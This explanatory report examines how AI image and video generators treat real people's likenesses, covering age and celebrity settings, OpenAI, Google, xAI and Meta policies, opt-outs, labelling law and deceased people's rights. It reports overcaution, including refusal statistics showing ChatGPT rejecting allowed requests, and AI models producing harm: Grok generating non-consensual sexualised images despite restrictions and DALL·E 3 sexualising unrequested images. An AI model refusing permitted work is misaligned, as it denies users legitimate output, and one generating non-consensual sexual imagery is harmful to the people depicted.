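|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ages | Allow | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| All ages | Block | No | No | Yes |
| Adults only | Allow | Yes | No | No |
| No people | Allow | No | No | No |

"Adults only" is a blunt way to protect real children because it also blocks images of invented ones. A publisher of illustrated school books would have to choose "all ages" and rely on the celebrity setting and Google's other filters to block images of the young actor. Neither setting has a separate option for real children who aren't famous.

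Defaults matter because many companies will never change them. Among Google's older Imagen models, Imagen 4 generation allowed images of people of all ages by default, while most other versions allowed only adults, including celebrities, according to Google Cloud's *Configure Responsible AI safety settings*.

Rules on images of minors can also depend on the user's location. Agentpedia, a site about AI tools, reported, citing Google's documentation, that users of Google's Gemini Omni Flash video model in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK may not upload or edit images containing minors.

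Other rules depend on the user's age. Google's *Generate & edit images with Gemini Apps* bars people under 18 who sign in with a personal account from using the image feature. This stops some teenagers from making fakes of their classmates, but it doesn't protect a teenager whose picture an adult uploads.

### Different wording, different protection

A system given only a text prompt has to work out the person's age from the words. *Adultification Bias in LLMs and Text-to-Image Models* (Castleman and Korolova, 2025) tested how consistently image models do this. Adultification is the tendency to see Black girls as older, more sexual and more culpable than White girls of the same age. All the girls in the study were invented, so it tested age rules, not the treatment of real people's likenesses.

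For the refusal test, the researchers asked Meta's image model for a "seductive" girl in a dress and changed only her race and age. They gave the age either as a number (10, 14 or 18) or as a stage of education (middle school, high school or college), and tried each prompt at least fifteen times. The model refused requests for Black girls less often than for White and Asian girls, with the largest gap for ten-year-olds, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

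The test was too small to settle the matter. If the model had refused all fifteen requests for White girls but only eleven of fifteen for Black girls, Fisher's exact test, which the researchers used, would have given a *p*-value of about 0.10, above the usual threshold of 0.05. A gap of 27 percentage points could therefore have been statistically insignificant.

Changing the wording had a much larger effect. When the prompt asked for a "high school" girl instead of a 14-year-old, refusals fell by 91% for Black girls and 74% for White girls. Some high-school students are 18, but most are younger, and a rule is weak if users can avoid it by writing "high school" instead of an age.

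The other models differed even more. Stable Diffusion, FLUX and Playground refused none of the prompts in the study, whatever the person's age. The researchers left out Google's Imagen because it refused so many requests for images of minors that they couldn't collect enough pictures.

Castleman and Korolova also had 192 people in the US estimate the ages of the girls in the generated pictures. When the prompt specified a 14-year-old, the Black girls in images from Meta's model looked about 1.2 years older than the White girls. For 18-year-olds, the gap was 2.2 years. Stable Diffusion and FLUX showed no consistent difference in that direction. A gap like Meta's could weaken a second check on the finished image, because a classifier that judges apparent age would be more likely to pass a Black girl as an adult. Publishing a single recall figure for all children could hide this failure.

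### Should women get more protection?

The argument for a gender rule starts from the deepfake count that the U.S. Copyright Office cited, in which nearly all the targets were women. If a user uploads a colleague's photo and asks for an image of them in swimwear, the request is probably more likely to be hostile when the colleague is a woman. A developer might therefore want its safety monitor to refuse such requests more readily when they involve women, just as a bank applies closer checks to the kinds of payment that fraudsters favour.

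Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of requests involving women's likenesses are hostile, compared with 2% of those involving men's. Out of 1,000 requests of each kind, refusing all those about women would block 100 hostile requests and 900 harmless ones, and would still let through 20 hostile requests about men. Some of the 900 would come from women editing pictures of themselves, perhaps to sell clothes or plan a holiday, so a rule meant to protect women would deny them a feature that men kept.

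The count understates how many men the rule leaves out, because it covered only posted videos. A blackmailer who makes a fake nude of a teenage boy has a reason not to post it, since the threat depends on withholding it. A man in a sexual deepfake also has as strong a claim to protection as a woman does, even if far fewer men are in that position.

The system would also have to guess gender. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial systems that classified gender from photographs of faces. The highest error rates were 0.8% for lighter-skinned men and 34.7% for darker-skinned women. Newer systems are probably better, but a woman misclassified as a man would still lose the extra protection. The system could make a contested judgement about transgender and non-binary people even when a user only wants to change someone's coat in a picture.

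Models can treat men and women differently even when no rule mentions gender. OpenAI found this when it prepared the training data for DALL·E 3. Women appeared disproportionately in the sexual images that its filters removed, partly because the internet contains more sexualised pictures of women and perhaps partly because the filter itself had learned a bias. Removing those images made the model less likely to depict women at all, so OpenAI loosened the broad filters and used narrower ones for graphic material.

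The early version of DALL·E 3 also produced suggestive pictures nobody had requested. One came from a prompt about a woman called Sarah looking shocked, with her arms folded near her chest. This happened with men too, but was especially noticeable with women. OpenAI added a step that detected these pictures and regenerated them while steering away from sexual content. The rate of suggestive pictures fell to 0.7% on prompts chosen to provoke the problem.

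If a model tends to sexualise women and a filter then blocks sexual images, a user who asks for a woman at a picnic will get more refusals than one who asks for a man. Steering the model towards an ordinary picnic protects dignity and removes the cause of the extra refusals, whereas a stricter filter for women would add to them.

### Categories that work alongside other rules

Age is the strongest candidate to add to a consent rule or a use rule, because it corrects errors that both can produce. A developer may decide to allow a revealing video of an adult who agrees to it, but should refuse if the person is 14, even if a parent consents. There is much less reason to let age alone decide ordinary edits, such as brightening a school photograph.

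Fame is more useful as evidence for judging a request than as the basis for a rule. A monitor that checks for deception should account for the fact that a realistic video of a senator resigning could move a stock market, and that hardly anyone would believe the senator was a clown. A system also has to recognise famous people to enforce their refusal to be depicted, as OpenAI found when users generated Bryan Cranston's likeness without his permission. Neither purpose requires treating all celebrities alike. The Finnish quiz-show host could ask for protection from fraudulent advertisements without the developer first deciding whether he is famous enough.

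Gender gives no comparable reason for a separate rule. A ban on sexual images of anyone who has not agreed to them already mostly protects women, who are the usual targets, and it also protects boys who are blackmailed with such images. Developers do need to break down their systems' errors by gender, and by race and age within each gender, because a system can perform well on average and still fail one group.

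If a developer still wants to block celebrities by default, it should give people like Xerost's artist a way to lift the block for uses they have licensed. The age limit on sexual content should have no such exemption.

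## Allowing depiction by default and forbidding harmful uses

Cartoonists, biographers and impressionists usually work without their subjects' permission. A rule that allows depiction by default gives users of generative models much the same freedom, except for forbidden uses such as fraud or sexual imagery.

### The case for not asking

Most pictures of real people harm nobody. A pupil may want the prime minister in a cartoon for the school newspaper, or a fan may want a footballer on a birthday card. Under a consent rule, both would need permission from someone who will probably never see the request. A ban on only harmful uses would allow both pictures. It also protects everyone equally, since a fraudulent advertisement breaks the rule whether it shows a film star or a dentist.

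History supports this argument only up to a point. In the 1858 case that Bariach and colleagues describe, the French court ordered the seizure of the actress's deathbed pictures, even though they were only drawings. With AI, anyone who can read and get online can now make a photorealistic picture of a well-known person in almost any scene, which used to take considerable skill. A caricature is visibly a drawing, while a photorealistic picture can pass for a photograph, so the long tradition of caricature is a better argument for letting models draw senators than for letting them counterfeit photographs of them.

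### OpenAI's change of March 2025

OpenAI began allowing pictures of adult public figures on 25 March 2025, with the same safeguards it applied to people in uploaded photographs. It designed these safeguards to block erotic and hateful images, among others. Public figures could also opt out of being depicted at all.

Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, explained the decision in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (Jang, 2025). Jang wanted the same policy for everyone and did not want the company to judge who was "important enough". The opt-out list was meant to let people decide for themselves whether they could be depicted.

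Jang also argued that developers overlook what people lose when a model refuses, because a harmful picture attracts attention but nobody notices the joke or lesson that a refusal prevented. OpenAI's staff often found themselves asking whether better memes were worth having if people could use them to hurt others. Jang thought this question unfairly weighed small, everyday benefits against a hypothetical worst case. This is a good argument for allowing clown pictures. It is much weaker when the worst case is severe or common, and OpenAI chose stronger protections for people under 18.

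Status still mattered under the opt-out. Jang described it as open to anyone the models could depict, whereas OpenAI offered it to "public figures" in its system card. A model can usually draw from a name only the people it learned in training, so the training data determined who could be depicted this way and had reason to opt out, a distinction Jang did not want staff to make. A town councillor the model had never learned to depict had nothing to opt out of, and relied on OpenAI's separate rule against editing photographs of people without their consent.

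OpenAI did not extend this approach to Sora, where public figures had to enrol first. It said its policies were tighter for Sora than for images because video was more realistic and added motion and sound.

### What "confuse authenticity" covers

OpenAI's usage policy forbids using someone's likeness "without their consent in ways that could confuse authenticity". The October 2025 version had the same wording. A request breaks this clause only if the person has not consented and the result could pass for real, so the clause allows a convincing fake of someone who has consented.

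OpenAI has also described its rule more strictly. In a letter to US senator Jeanne Shaheen about the first version of Sora, it referred to policies against using someone's likeness "without their permission", and did not limit this to deceptive uses. The phrase may have been shorthand, but taken literally it would forbid the clown picture of a senator that the current clause allows.

The table applies the current clause to the six test requests, assuming that the results are photorealistic.

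| Request | Could it pass for real? | Which half decides | Result under this clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senator as a circus clown | Hardly | Deception | Allow |
| Colleague in swimwear | Yes | Consent | Forbid unless the colleague agreed |
| Dead grandmother smiling | To strangers | Unclear | Depends on who might see it |
| King giving an invented speech | Yes | Consent | Forbid unless someone can agree for him |
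| 15-year-old actor on a film poster | Yes | Consent | Forbid without valid consent |
| Socrates in a café | No | Deception | Allow |

Whether the policy allows the grandmother's clip depends on the word "could". Her relatives know the clip was made from a photograph, but a stranger might mistake it for old film. The policy doesn't specify whose confusion counts, or who can consent for someone who has died. For the young actor, an age rule may decide the case before this clause applies.

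The clause also fails to protect viewers when the person depicted wants to deceive them. A candidate could approve a fake video of himself pulling a child from a river, and his consent would satisfy the clause even though the video could mislead voters. OpenAI has to rely on its separate bans on deceit and political campaigning to stop such a video. Other parts of the policy forbid harassment, defamation and non-consensual intimate content even when the fake is obvious, so a fake nude of the colleague would still break the rules.

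OpenAI's filters may be stricter than this wording. In *Feature Request*, a thread on the company's developer forum, tong-118 asked OpenAI to exempt fine art from its limits on pictures of public figures, arguing that a painting is less likely to deceive than a photorealistic image. The clause already supports that distinction. Someone promised in a reply to log the request, but nobody in the thread gave an example of a refused painting.

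### What Google and xAI forbid

Google also bars users of its Gemini apps from making content designed to mislead, including content that misrepresents real people, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. Google separately tells users not to violate other people's privacy rights, but its help page on image generation offers no opt-out to the people depicted.

Google has also filtered by who is in the picture. TechYes' *Googles nano banana pro generates excellent conspiracy fuel*, a copy of a Verge report, said that Gemini prohibited content involving figures such as the US president, though Google had no official list of banned content. Gemini readily made pictures of a second gunman at Dealey Plaza, where John F. Kennedy was shot, and of the White House on fire. A filter for famous faces would miss both pictures because the deception doesn't depend on a recognisable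 face.

xAI, the maker of the Grok chatbot, names a particular use. SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), which covers xAI's services, took effect on 14 August. It forbids "undressing or nudifying real persons" and altering their likeness to show them in a sexual context, as quoted by ConductAtlas. This rule applies even if nobody would mistake the picture for a real photograph.

xAI has had trouble enforcing such limits. In January 2026, after users had altered photographs of real women to remove their clothes, the company said it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing, according to Bloomberg Government's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). Reuters later found that Grok was still making sexualised images of people without their consent, as summarised in the OECD's *Grok AI Continues to Generate Non-Consensual Sexualized Images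 Despite Restrictions* (2026).

### Which harms a model can see

To enforce a rule against harmful uses, a model has to recognize the harm from the request, and some harms aren't apparent there. Bariach and colleagues sort the harms of AI likenesses into seven groups and separate harms that anyone can see in the picture from harms that depend on context. A nude image of a real person can harm that person whatever the viewer knows. A fake picture of Donald Trump under arrest may have little political effect on a viewer who knows nothing about him or his court cases.

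The first column below lists their seven groups. The other columns cover what a model could detect and whether telling viewers that the picture is AI-generated would help.

| Harm | Example | What the model can see | Would a label help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputational | Will Smith as Hitler in an invented Netflix series | The scene, but not whether people will believe it | Yes, if the damage depends on belief |
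| Sexual | A nude image of a real adult | The nudity, but not whether the person agreed | No |
| Child sexual abuse imagery | A sexual image of a child | The sexual content and the apparent age | No |
| Security | A celebrity's face in a fraudulent advertisement | Often only an ordinary portrait | Yes, if the victim sees it |
| Representational | Japan's emperor at lunch in a setting that misrepresents Japanese life | The mistake in the output, if the model knows the culture | No |
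| Misinformation | A politician's invented arrest | The scene, but not the caption or audience | Yes, if it stays attached |
| Illocutionary, meaning that someone has to speak when they would rather not | A politician denying an invented event | Usually nothing | Partly |

Private people also suffer the last harm. They may have to spend weeks asking platforms to remove a fake, with no press office to do it for them.

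Bullying is especially hard to detect. In March 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that users might harass someone in ways that "would only be apparent to the intended recipient". A picture of a colleague with a huge cake could be a birthday greeting or a taunt about an eating disorder. Jang gave the example of "make this person heavier", which OpenAI's model used to refuse, and objected that the refusal implied there was something offensive about being heavy. A novelist might have a good reason to make that edit, but a teenager could use the same words to torment a classmate, and the prompt alone isn't enough to distinguish them.

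In OpenAI's own tests, extra caution led to more refusals of allowed requests. The tests used 1,266 prompts about violent, abusive or hateful images, written by human testers. OpenAI's filters alone scored 91.4% for avoiding forbidden output and 91.7% for not refusing allowed requests. When ChatGPT could also refuse requests, the first score rose to 95.2% but the second fell to 79.5%. The prompts were deliberately difficult and many may not have involved real people, so these figures don't measure how often OpenAI's likeness rules fail.

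OpenAI's newer tests don't settle that question either, because OpenAI gives no separate figure for depictions of real people. The system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 puts "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people" in a miscellaneous category with religious satire and attempts to bypass safeguards. In that category, 1.64% of hostile prompts to one model and 1.53% to the other produced an unsafe image that would have reached the user.

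A developer that also runs a social network can see more of how its model's pictures are used. Fortune (2026) called X, where many users make and share Grok's pictures, a built-in distribution system for Grok. When a user makes a picture there, X can examine the caption, the replies and any complaint from the person depicted. A company that controls both generation and sharing has less reason to leave the harms of sharing to others. Yet Fortune reported that many women's complaints to X went unanswered while the pictures stayed online.

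### Labels as a substitute for permission

If the only harm is deception, a label might remove it without giving the person depicted a veto. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires such labels. Providers of AI systems must mark their output so that software can recognise it as AI-generated, and deployers (those who use the systems) must disclose that a deepfake is artificial.

These duties began to apply on 2 August 2026, but systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply with the marking duty, according to the law firms Addleshaw Goddard (2026) and Reed Smith. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) describes a voluntary code with practical steps for both groups. The labels are meant to reduce the risk of deception, according to SCL's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and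 labelling AI-generated content* (2026).

The Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so a teenager who posts a fake of a classmate for fun has no duty to label it. The file may still contain the provider's mark, but that helps viewers only if the platform detects the mark and tells them. OpenAI adds a provenance record and SynthID, Google DeepMind's invisible watermark, to images from ChatGPT Images 2.5. Someone who receives a screenshot in a group chat may see no sign of either.

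Even a perfect label would not prevent some harms. The colleague's co-workers may know that the swimwear picture is fake and pass it around anyway. A voice actor can lose work to a clearly labelled copy of her voice. EU lawmakers seem to accept that labels are not enough for sexual images. They have agreed to prohibit AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual content, including apps that "nudify" photographs, according to *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video*, a decision by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content moderation.

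Labels also expose a weakness in OpenAI's likeness clause. If a large "AI-generated" caption keeps the swimwear picture from confusing anyone, the clause no longer requires the colleague's consent. OpenAI would then have to treat the picture as harassment, which may not be evident from the request, or as intimate content, which may not include swimwear. A developer could close this gap by requiring consent for revealing edits of real people, labeled or not.

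### What it takes to opt out

An opt-out gives some control to people who object to a use the developer allows, but only if they know about it, and many may not. In April 2025, soon after OpenAI introduced its opt-out, a comment from the University of Technology Sydney, UTS (2025), observed that "our politicians" had either decided against using it or did not know it existed. Politicians have staff to follow such news, so private people are probably even less likely to hear of an opt-out.

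Meta tried an opt-out that covered far more people. On 7 July 2026 it launched Muse Image, an image generator that let users tag any adult's public Instagram account and put that person in a picture. Without uploading a photograph, users could depict people whom an image model could not depict from a name alone. Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026) reports that Meta did not notify the people depicted and that account holders who objected had to opt out.

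The campaign group Public Citizen called this "the creepiest possible path". The talent agency CAA wanted protection to be the default, and SAG-AFTRA posted instructions for finding the opt-out in Instagram's settings (Tubefilter, 2026). Meta replied that it had built in strong controls. CMS's *Meta's Muse image rollout shows why transparency matters in AI* (2026) reports that Meta discontinued the feature three days after launch in response to the criticism. Three days was too short to learn how many people would have opted out, but the reaction suggests that a default many people accept for senators is much harder to defend for everyone with a public Instagram account.

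People also have to opt out with each developer separately. Suppose that ten companies offer image generators and someone has an 80% chance of finding and completing each company's form. If those chances are independent, the person has only about an 11% chance of opting out of all ten. The real figure may be higher, because someone who completes one form is more likely to complete the next, but if they miss even one company, a determined user can still depict them with that company's generator.

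Proving one's identity adds more work. OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* describes how people can ask for a related protection, keeping their personal information out of ChatGPT's answers. Applicants must supply proof of identity, such as a government ID, along with links to the chats in question and detailed reasons. OpenAI then weighs the applicant's privacy against free expression and the public interest, taking into account their role in public life, and may refuse. An image opt-out could skip that weighing, but it would still need an identity check to prevent someone from opting out another person, such as a president.

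To honour an opt-out, the developer has to recognise the person. Blocking a name misses prompts that describe the person without naming them, and it can affect other people who share the name. Blocking "Chris Evans" to protect the American actor would also block the British broadcaster. Checking faces avoids that problem, but the developer would need reference pictures of people who want less to do with its product. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's Sora 2 Will Not Recreate Your Copyrighted Character*, OpenAI has complained that opt-outs create "significant implementation challenges", though it was discussing the use of copyrighted works for training.

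Some talent agencies sent Sora opt-out notices on their clients' behalf, according to TheWrap's *Protecting Your Likeness From AI*.

OpenAI does not appear to have published how many people have used its opt-out for images. Even a count would be hard to interpret, since a low number could mean that everyone else is content or that hardly anyone has heard of the form. A survey would reveal more if it asked people whom the model can depict whether they know about the opt-out and whether they want it. It is also unclear whether the 2025 arrangement still applies, since the September 2026 system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 doesn't mention it.

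An opt-out that works perfectly gives people back the veto over their depiction that a rule against harmful uses is supposed to avoid. OpenAI's 2025 offer covered any depiction of a public figure, so a senator could have blocked every picture of them as a clown by filling out a form. A developer could avoid this by limiting the opt-out to depictions that might pass for real. The senator could then refuse a fake press conference without also blocking the clown pictures.

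## Dead people, their families and their estates

A dead person cannot consent to the use of their likeness or opt out of it. Under a consent rule, somebody else has to give permission, but the legal right to give it may have expired or may belong to a company that bought it. A category rule based on fame has to specify when a dead celebrity becomes a historical figure. A use rule that forbids harassment has to specify whether a user can harass a dead person, who will never know about it. Defamation law is little help, because in the United States it generally protects only the living.

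### How Sora treated the dead

When Sora launched in September 2025, OpenAI blocked depictions of living public figures who had not enrolled but let users depict "historical figures". Michigan Public (2025) reported that users made fake footage of Princess Diana, John F. Kennedy and Malcolm X. Axios' *OpenAI's Sora deepfakes of Robin Williams, George Carlin spark outrage* (2025) describes other clips of the physicist Stephen Hawking doing tricks in his wheelchair and Martin Luther King Jr. stumbling through a speech. No Film School's *Sora 2 Bans Celebrity Deepfakes After SAG, Bryan Cranston Complaints* describes a viral video of Michael Jackson taking a selfie with Bryan Cranston. OpenAI's rules prohibited only the use of Cranston's likeness, because Jackson was dead.

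On 7 October Zelda Williams, daughter of the actor Robin Williams, asked people on Instagram to stop sending her AI videos of her father. She wrote that it was "NOT what he'd want". IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Tightens Sora Rules on Dead-Celeb Clips* shows that Bernice King replied the same day, saying she felt the same about her father. Kelly Carlin, daughter of the comedian George Carlin, said she was getting emails about such videos every day.

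OpenAI responded on 8 October, citing "strong free speech interests" in depicting historical figures, but said that representatives of "recently deceased" public figures could ask it not to use the figures' likenesses. It did not tell Axios how recent a death had to be, so it was unclear whether the policy covered Robin Williams, who had been dead for eleven years, or King, who had been dead for fifty-seven.

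On 16 October, OpenAI and King's estate announced in a joint statement that OpenAI had paused videos of him at the estate's request while it strengthened its safeguards for historical figures. The statement offered the opt-out to "authorized representatives or estate owners" and no longer required the death to be recent. *OpenAI pauses AI-generated deepfakes of Martin Luther King Jr. on Sora 2* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) pointed out that it was still unclear how OpenAI would tell a public figure from a historical one.

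Bernice King wrote that many of the videos "never rose to the level of free speech. They were foolishness." Free speech protects foolish speech too, so this doesn't answer OpenAI's argument directly. Her complaint is about dignity, which labelling a video as fake would not address. She also argued that her father was never an elected official, but he was still a major political figure, and teachers, critics and film-makers have good reasons to depict him.

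OpenAI had no formal process for opting out, and a Hollywood agency executive called attempts to opt out "slow and cumbersome", according to The A.V. Club's *You can't make "disrespectful" videos of Martin Luther King Jr. in Sora*. The opt-out also didn't help public figures with no surviving family or estate. The arrangement ended when Sora closed about six months later.

### What California and New York protect

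Because Congress has not passed the NO FAKES Act, an American estate's rights depend on state law. California added a rule on digital replicas of the dead in 2024 (AGORA, *California AB 1836*), and New York rewrote its rule in December 2025. The table uses Counsel Stack's June 2026 copy of the California statute and the amended New York text in Public.Law's *N.Y. Civil Rights Law Section 50-F*.

| | California | New York |
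|---|---|---|
| People covered | Anyone whose name, voice or likeness had commercial value at death, or because of it | Professional actors, singers, dancers and musicians whose likeness had such value and who lived in New York when they died |
| Length of protection | 70 years after death | 40 years after death |
| Replicas that need consent | Those in video or sound recordings | Those in video, sound recordings or live music |
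| Main exceptions | News, criticism, scholarship, satire, documentary and biography | News, criticism, satire, political works, documentary and biography |
| Is a disclaimer a defence? | No, though it may help a biographical work | No |
| Minimum damages | $10,000 | $2,000 |

Both states also have an older rule against using dead people's likenesses in merchandise and advertising, which in New York covers non-performers too.

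New York's original law applied to a replica only if the public was likely to think the rights holder had authorised it, and a conspicuous disclaimer in the credits was enough to rule that out. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the civil rights law* (2025) removes both provisions. Rights holders now need to show only that the use was unauthorised and that the user knew it, according to the law firm alert MSK's *New York State Legislature’s Preliminary Response to AI* (2025). A clearly labelled replica of a dead singer could therefore comply with OpenAI's ban on likenesses that "confuse authenticity" and still break New York law.

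In California, a biographical film loses its exemption if its makers intend to pass it off as an authentic recording and succeed. A disclaimer could help them by making viewers less likely to mistake the film for one. Both states exempt political campaigns, so neither statute would stop a campaign from showing a dead film star endorsing its candidate, though election law might.

The place and date of death can matter more than any of these details. New York's law covers only people who died on or after 29 May 2021, as the legal scholar Tyler Ochoa explains (Ochoa, in *New York’s New Post-Mortem Right of Publicity Law Comes Into Effect*). Courts applying California law look to the law of the place where the person was living. The three best-known names in the Sora dispute therefore had quite different protection:

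- Robin Williams lived in California, so his rights there last until 2084.
- King lived in Georgia. Its supreme court held in 1982, in a case about plastic busts of him, that the right of publicity survives death.
- Princess Diana lived in Britain, and in 2002 a US appeals court rejected her estate's publicity claim because British law recognised no such right.

A developer with users everywhere will probably want one rule for all three. It could still use the public registers that both states keep of people who claim a dead person's rights. Heirs have a reason to register, because they cannot recover damages for uses before registration. But an entry shows only that someone has made a claim, and two people might claim the same rights.

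### Who may decide

**The person's recorded wishes** deserve the most respect, but few people leave any. Robin Williams did. The Hollywood Reporter reported in 2015 that his trust had passed his publicity rights to a charity and restricted their exploitation for 25 years after his death. Those terms gave his daughter some evidence for what she said about his wishes, at least for commercial uses. Harbinja and colleagues propose letting anyone leave an enforceable "do not bot me" instruction.

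**Close family** usually knew the person best, and strangers send them generated videos of the person. But relatives quarrel, and some would like to stop honest biographies as well as cruel jokes.

**The rights owner** is easier to identify because ownership is documented. Both states treat these rights as property that heirs can sell, so the owner may be a company whose staff never met the person. A contract the person signed stays valid even if the family objects.

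If nobody's permission is required to use a dead person's likeness after a set time, historians don't have to trace heirs once that time has passed. Any cut-off is somewhat arbitrary. A limit of 70 years after death would give Martin Luther King Jr.'s estate a say until 2038, while a 40-year limit would have ended that say in 2008.

A dead person's estate and relatives can disagree, as Martin Luther King Jr.'s did. In 2014 his estate sued his daughter Bernice for his Nobel medal and travelling Bible, after her two brothers outvoted her on whether to sell them. A similar vote could presumably have licensed a digital replica of him over her objection. In 2025 she and the estate both wanted Sora videos of him stopped, so OpenAI did not have to choose between them.

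California's default shares can produce the same result. If an actor leaves a widow, three children and no will, the widow owns half the rights and each child owns a sixth. Consent requires more than half, so the widow and one child, with two-thirds between them, can license a replica that the other two children object to. If all three children oppose her, each side has half and neither can license anything.

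A developer doesn't have to accept every licence that the law allows. It could refuse to make a replica that contradicts the dead person's written instructions, even if the owner of the likeness rights approves. If the person left no instructions, the owner is the natural one to ask about an advertisement. The family has a stronger claim than the owner does to object to a realistic video that humiliates the person, because the owner may not have lost anything.

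### Can anyone wrong the dead?

The distress of relatives is reason enough to take some requests seriously. Whether a video can also wrong King himself is an old philosophical question. Epicurus gave the classic argument against posthumous harm in his *Letter to Menoeceus*: while we exist, death is absent, and once death comes, we no longer exist. If harm requires someone to suffer it, the video cannot harm King.

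Thomas Nagel disputed part of Epicurus's argument in his essay "Death" (1970), claiming that harm does not have to be felt. A man whose friends ridicule him behind his back suffers a misfortune, Nagel argued, even if he never finds out. But the man in this example is alive, and Epicurus's defenders can reply that the dead no longer exist to be harmed.

George Pitcher's "The Misfortunes of the Dead" (1984) argues that the victim of a posthumous harm is the living person who once existed, and that a later event can make it true that this person's life went worse. Pitcher used an example to show that this doesn't require the present to change the past. If the world blows up during the next presidency, it is already true today that the current president is the second to last, although the explosion causes nothing today. Joel Feinberg adopted this account in *Harm to Others* (1984). He understood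 harm as a setback to a person's interests, and some interests, such as a good name, can be defeated after death.

The account awkwardly implies that if a video made in 2025 harms the living King, he was already worse off in 1963, though nobody could have known it. In "Posthumous Interests and Posthumous Respect" (1981), Ernest Partridge had rejected the idea that interests survive death, arguing that nothing can matter to someone who no longer exists. He still thought people should honour the wishes of the dead, since the living all benefit from a practice that will protect their own wishes later. Joan Callahan's "On Harming the Dead" (1987) traced the belief that we can harm the dead to our habit of picturing them as they were when alive.

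The two sides agree about many practical cases. Both can support obeying a written refusal and object to tormenting a daughter with videos of her father. They disagree about a man who dies with no family or friends, having written in his diary, but told nobody, that he never wanted anyone to imitate him. On Feinberg's view, a user who reads the diary and builds a chatbot of him anyway may wrong him. On Partridge's view, the objection has to rest on how ignoring such wishes affects the living.

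A developer can write a policy without settling whether the dead can be wronged. Even if they can, that does not mean their heirs should control every depiction, because an heir who sells a replica against the dead person's wishes may be wronging that person.

### Chatbots of private people

Most dead people never had a likeness with commercial value, so neither state's replica law protects them. Companies sell services that turn a dead relative's letters into a chatbot, recordings into a synthetic voice, or photographs into a speaking avatar.

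In October 2024, Drew Crecente received an internet alert about his daughter Jennifer Ann, whose former boyfriend had murdered her in 2006, when she was 18. Someone had used her name and yearbook photograph to make a chatbot on Character.AI, a service where users create characters and talk to them. The Washington Post reported that month that the company removed the bot after the family complained and said that it broke the rules on impersonation. The rule was already in place, but the company enforced it only after her father happened to find the bot.

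Other chatbots are built with the help of the person they imitate. *Beloved Afterlives* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) describes how James Vlahos recorded about twelve hour-long interviews with his dying father and built a "Dadbot" from the stories, jokes and songs. Most of its replies came from things his father had said, and it sometimes had no answer. Michael Bommer, who had terminal cancer, recorded 300 phrases so that the company Eternos could copy his voice. His system used large language models, so it could also give answers he had never recorded. Bommer welcomed the project, but his wife was unsure whether she would use it after his death.

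After Jessica Pereira died, her fiancé, Joshua Barbeau, used old text and Facebook messages to simulate her on a service called Project December. She had not agreed to this. He probably knew better than anyone whether the replies sounded like her, but that did not show that she would have wanted them.

A stranger has a much weaker claim. In March 2024 someone circulated a synthetic video of the dead Chinese celebrity Qiao Renliang greeting his fans. His father asked for its removal, saying nobody had consulted the family. According to later reports, platforms had taken such content down, though Shi and DiFranzo could not verify how completely.

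### The audit of 93 services

Shi and DiFranzo also examined what 93 services tell the public. Fifty-three were for dead people, including 24 that offered only static memorials, and 17 were for dead pets. The other 23 were general tools for copying a voice, face or personality. They read web pages, terms and help pages without opening accounts, and marked information as "thin" if it was missing, vague or generic.

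| Topic | Services for dead people (of 53) | All services (of 93) |
|---|---|---|
| Consent or authority to create | 51 | 82 |
| Objection or redress | 49 | 82 |
| Deletion or export | 45 | 77 |

Fifty-three of the 93 relied on the uploader's word that they were entitled to copy the person. This is the same attestation problem, but a dead person can't contradict the uploader. Only 11 described a clear process for impersonation complaints or takedowns. Another 52 had a generic report form, 12 gave just an email address, and 18 showed no way to report a problem.

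These counts come from public documents, and a company may handle complaints well in private, so they don't measure how many services ignore objections. The consent figure also depends on a demanding definition. Information about whether the depicted person had taken part was thin for 65 services, and the total reached 82 only when the researchers also counted missing information about family disputes. One person did most of the coding, and the sample leans towards English-language services. Excluding the 20 least certain cases made little difference, as consent information was thin for 64 of the remaining 73.

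The gap still matters to outsiders. Someone in Drew Crecente's position has no account and sees only the public pages, so he can't use a complaints process that appears after login.

### Permission after the chatbot exists

Shi and DiFranzo argue that one act of consent cannot cover a chatbot that keeps changing. Bommer authorised his chatbot, but the company may later replace the model that generates its answers. Control may pass to his wife, and then to someone he never chose. The source material may include other people's messages, and a private recording may become public and affect people who had no part in making it. Shi and DiFranzo instead propose "relational authority", in which the creator, relatives, provider and audience can all have claims that change as the chatbot does.

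In practice, they want each service to do the following:

1. Record who created the likeness, on what authority, and whether the person took part.
2. Show users which words the person recorded and which ones the model invented.
3. Let affected people object without an account, preserve the disputed material, and explain the decision.
4. Offer separate ways to export the source material, pause the chatbot, transfer control and delete it.

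An objection would trigger a review but would not give every relative a veto. If a brother objects to one family photograph, the service could remove it and leave the rest of his sister's memorial alone, which is better than having to delete everything or ignore him. But a relative with a grudge could file repeated objections, and a small company may be poorly equipped to judge a family feud. Nobody has yet tested whether the process would help.

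The argument is strongest for hosted chatbots, which keep producing new words in the person's name. When an image generator turns a photograph into a four-second video, its operator has much less to supervise afterwards and cannot pause a copy the user has already saved.

### The grandmother, King and Socrates

The three requests about dead people come out differently under each policy.

| Request | Consent rule | Category rule | Use rule |
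|---|---|---|---|
| Make a dead grandmother smile | Allow on the user's word, unless a relative has objected | Allow, if the photograph shows her as an adult | Allow |
| Show King giving an invented speech | Refuse unless his estate agrees | Allow if historical figures are exempt; refuse if all famous people are blocked | Refuse if it could pass for archive footage |
| Put Socrates in a café | Refuse, unless the right to object expires | Same as for King | Allow |

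If a user asks for a clip of his dead grandmother smiling, a strict consent rule would require a death certificate and proof of who else is in the family, which is far too much for such a request. The user's word is weak evidence, but a mistake would usually do little harm. The answer should change if he wants the clip to show her saying that she meant to leave him the house, because relatives or a court might take it as evidence.

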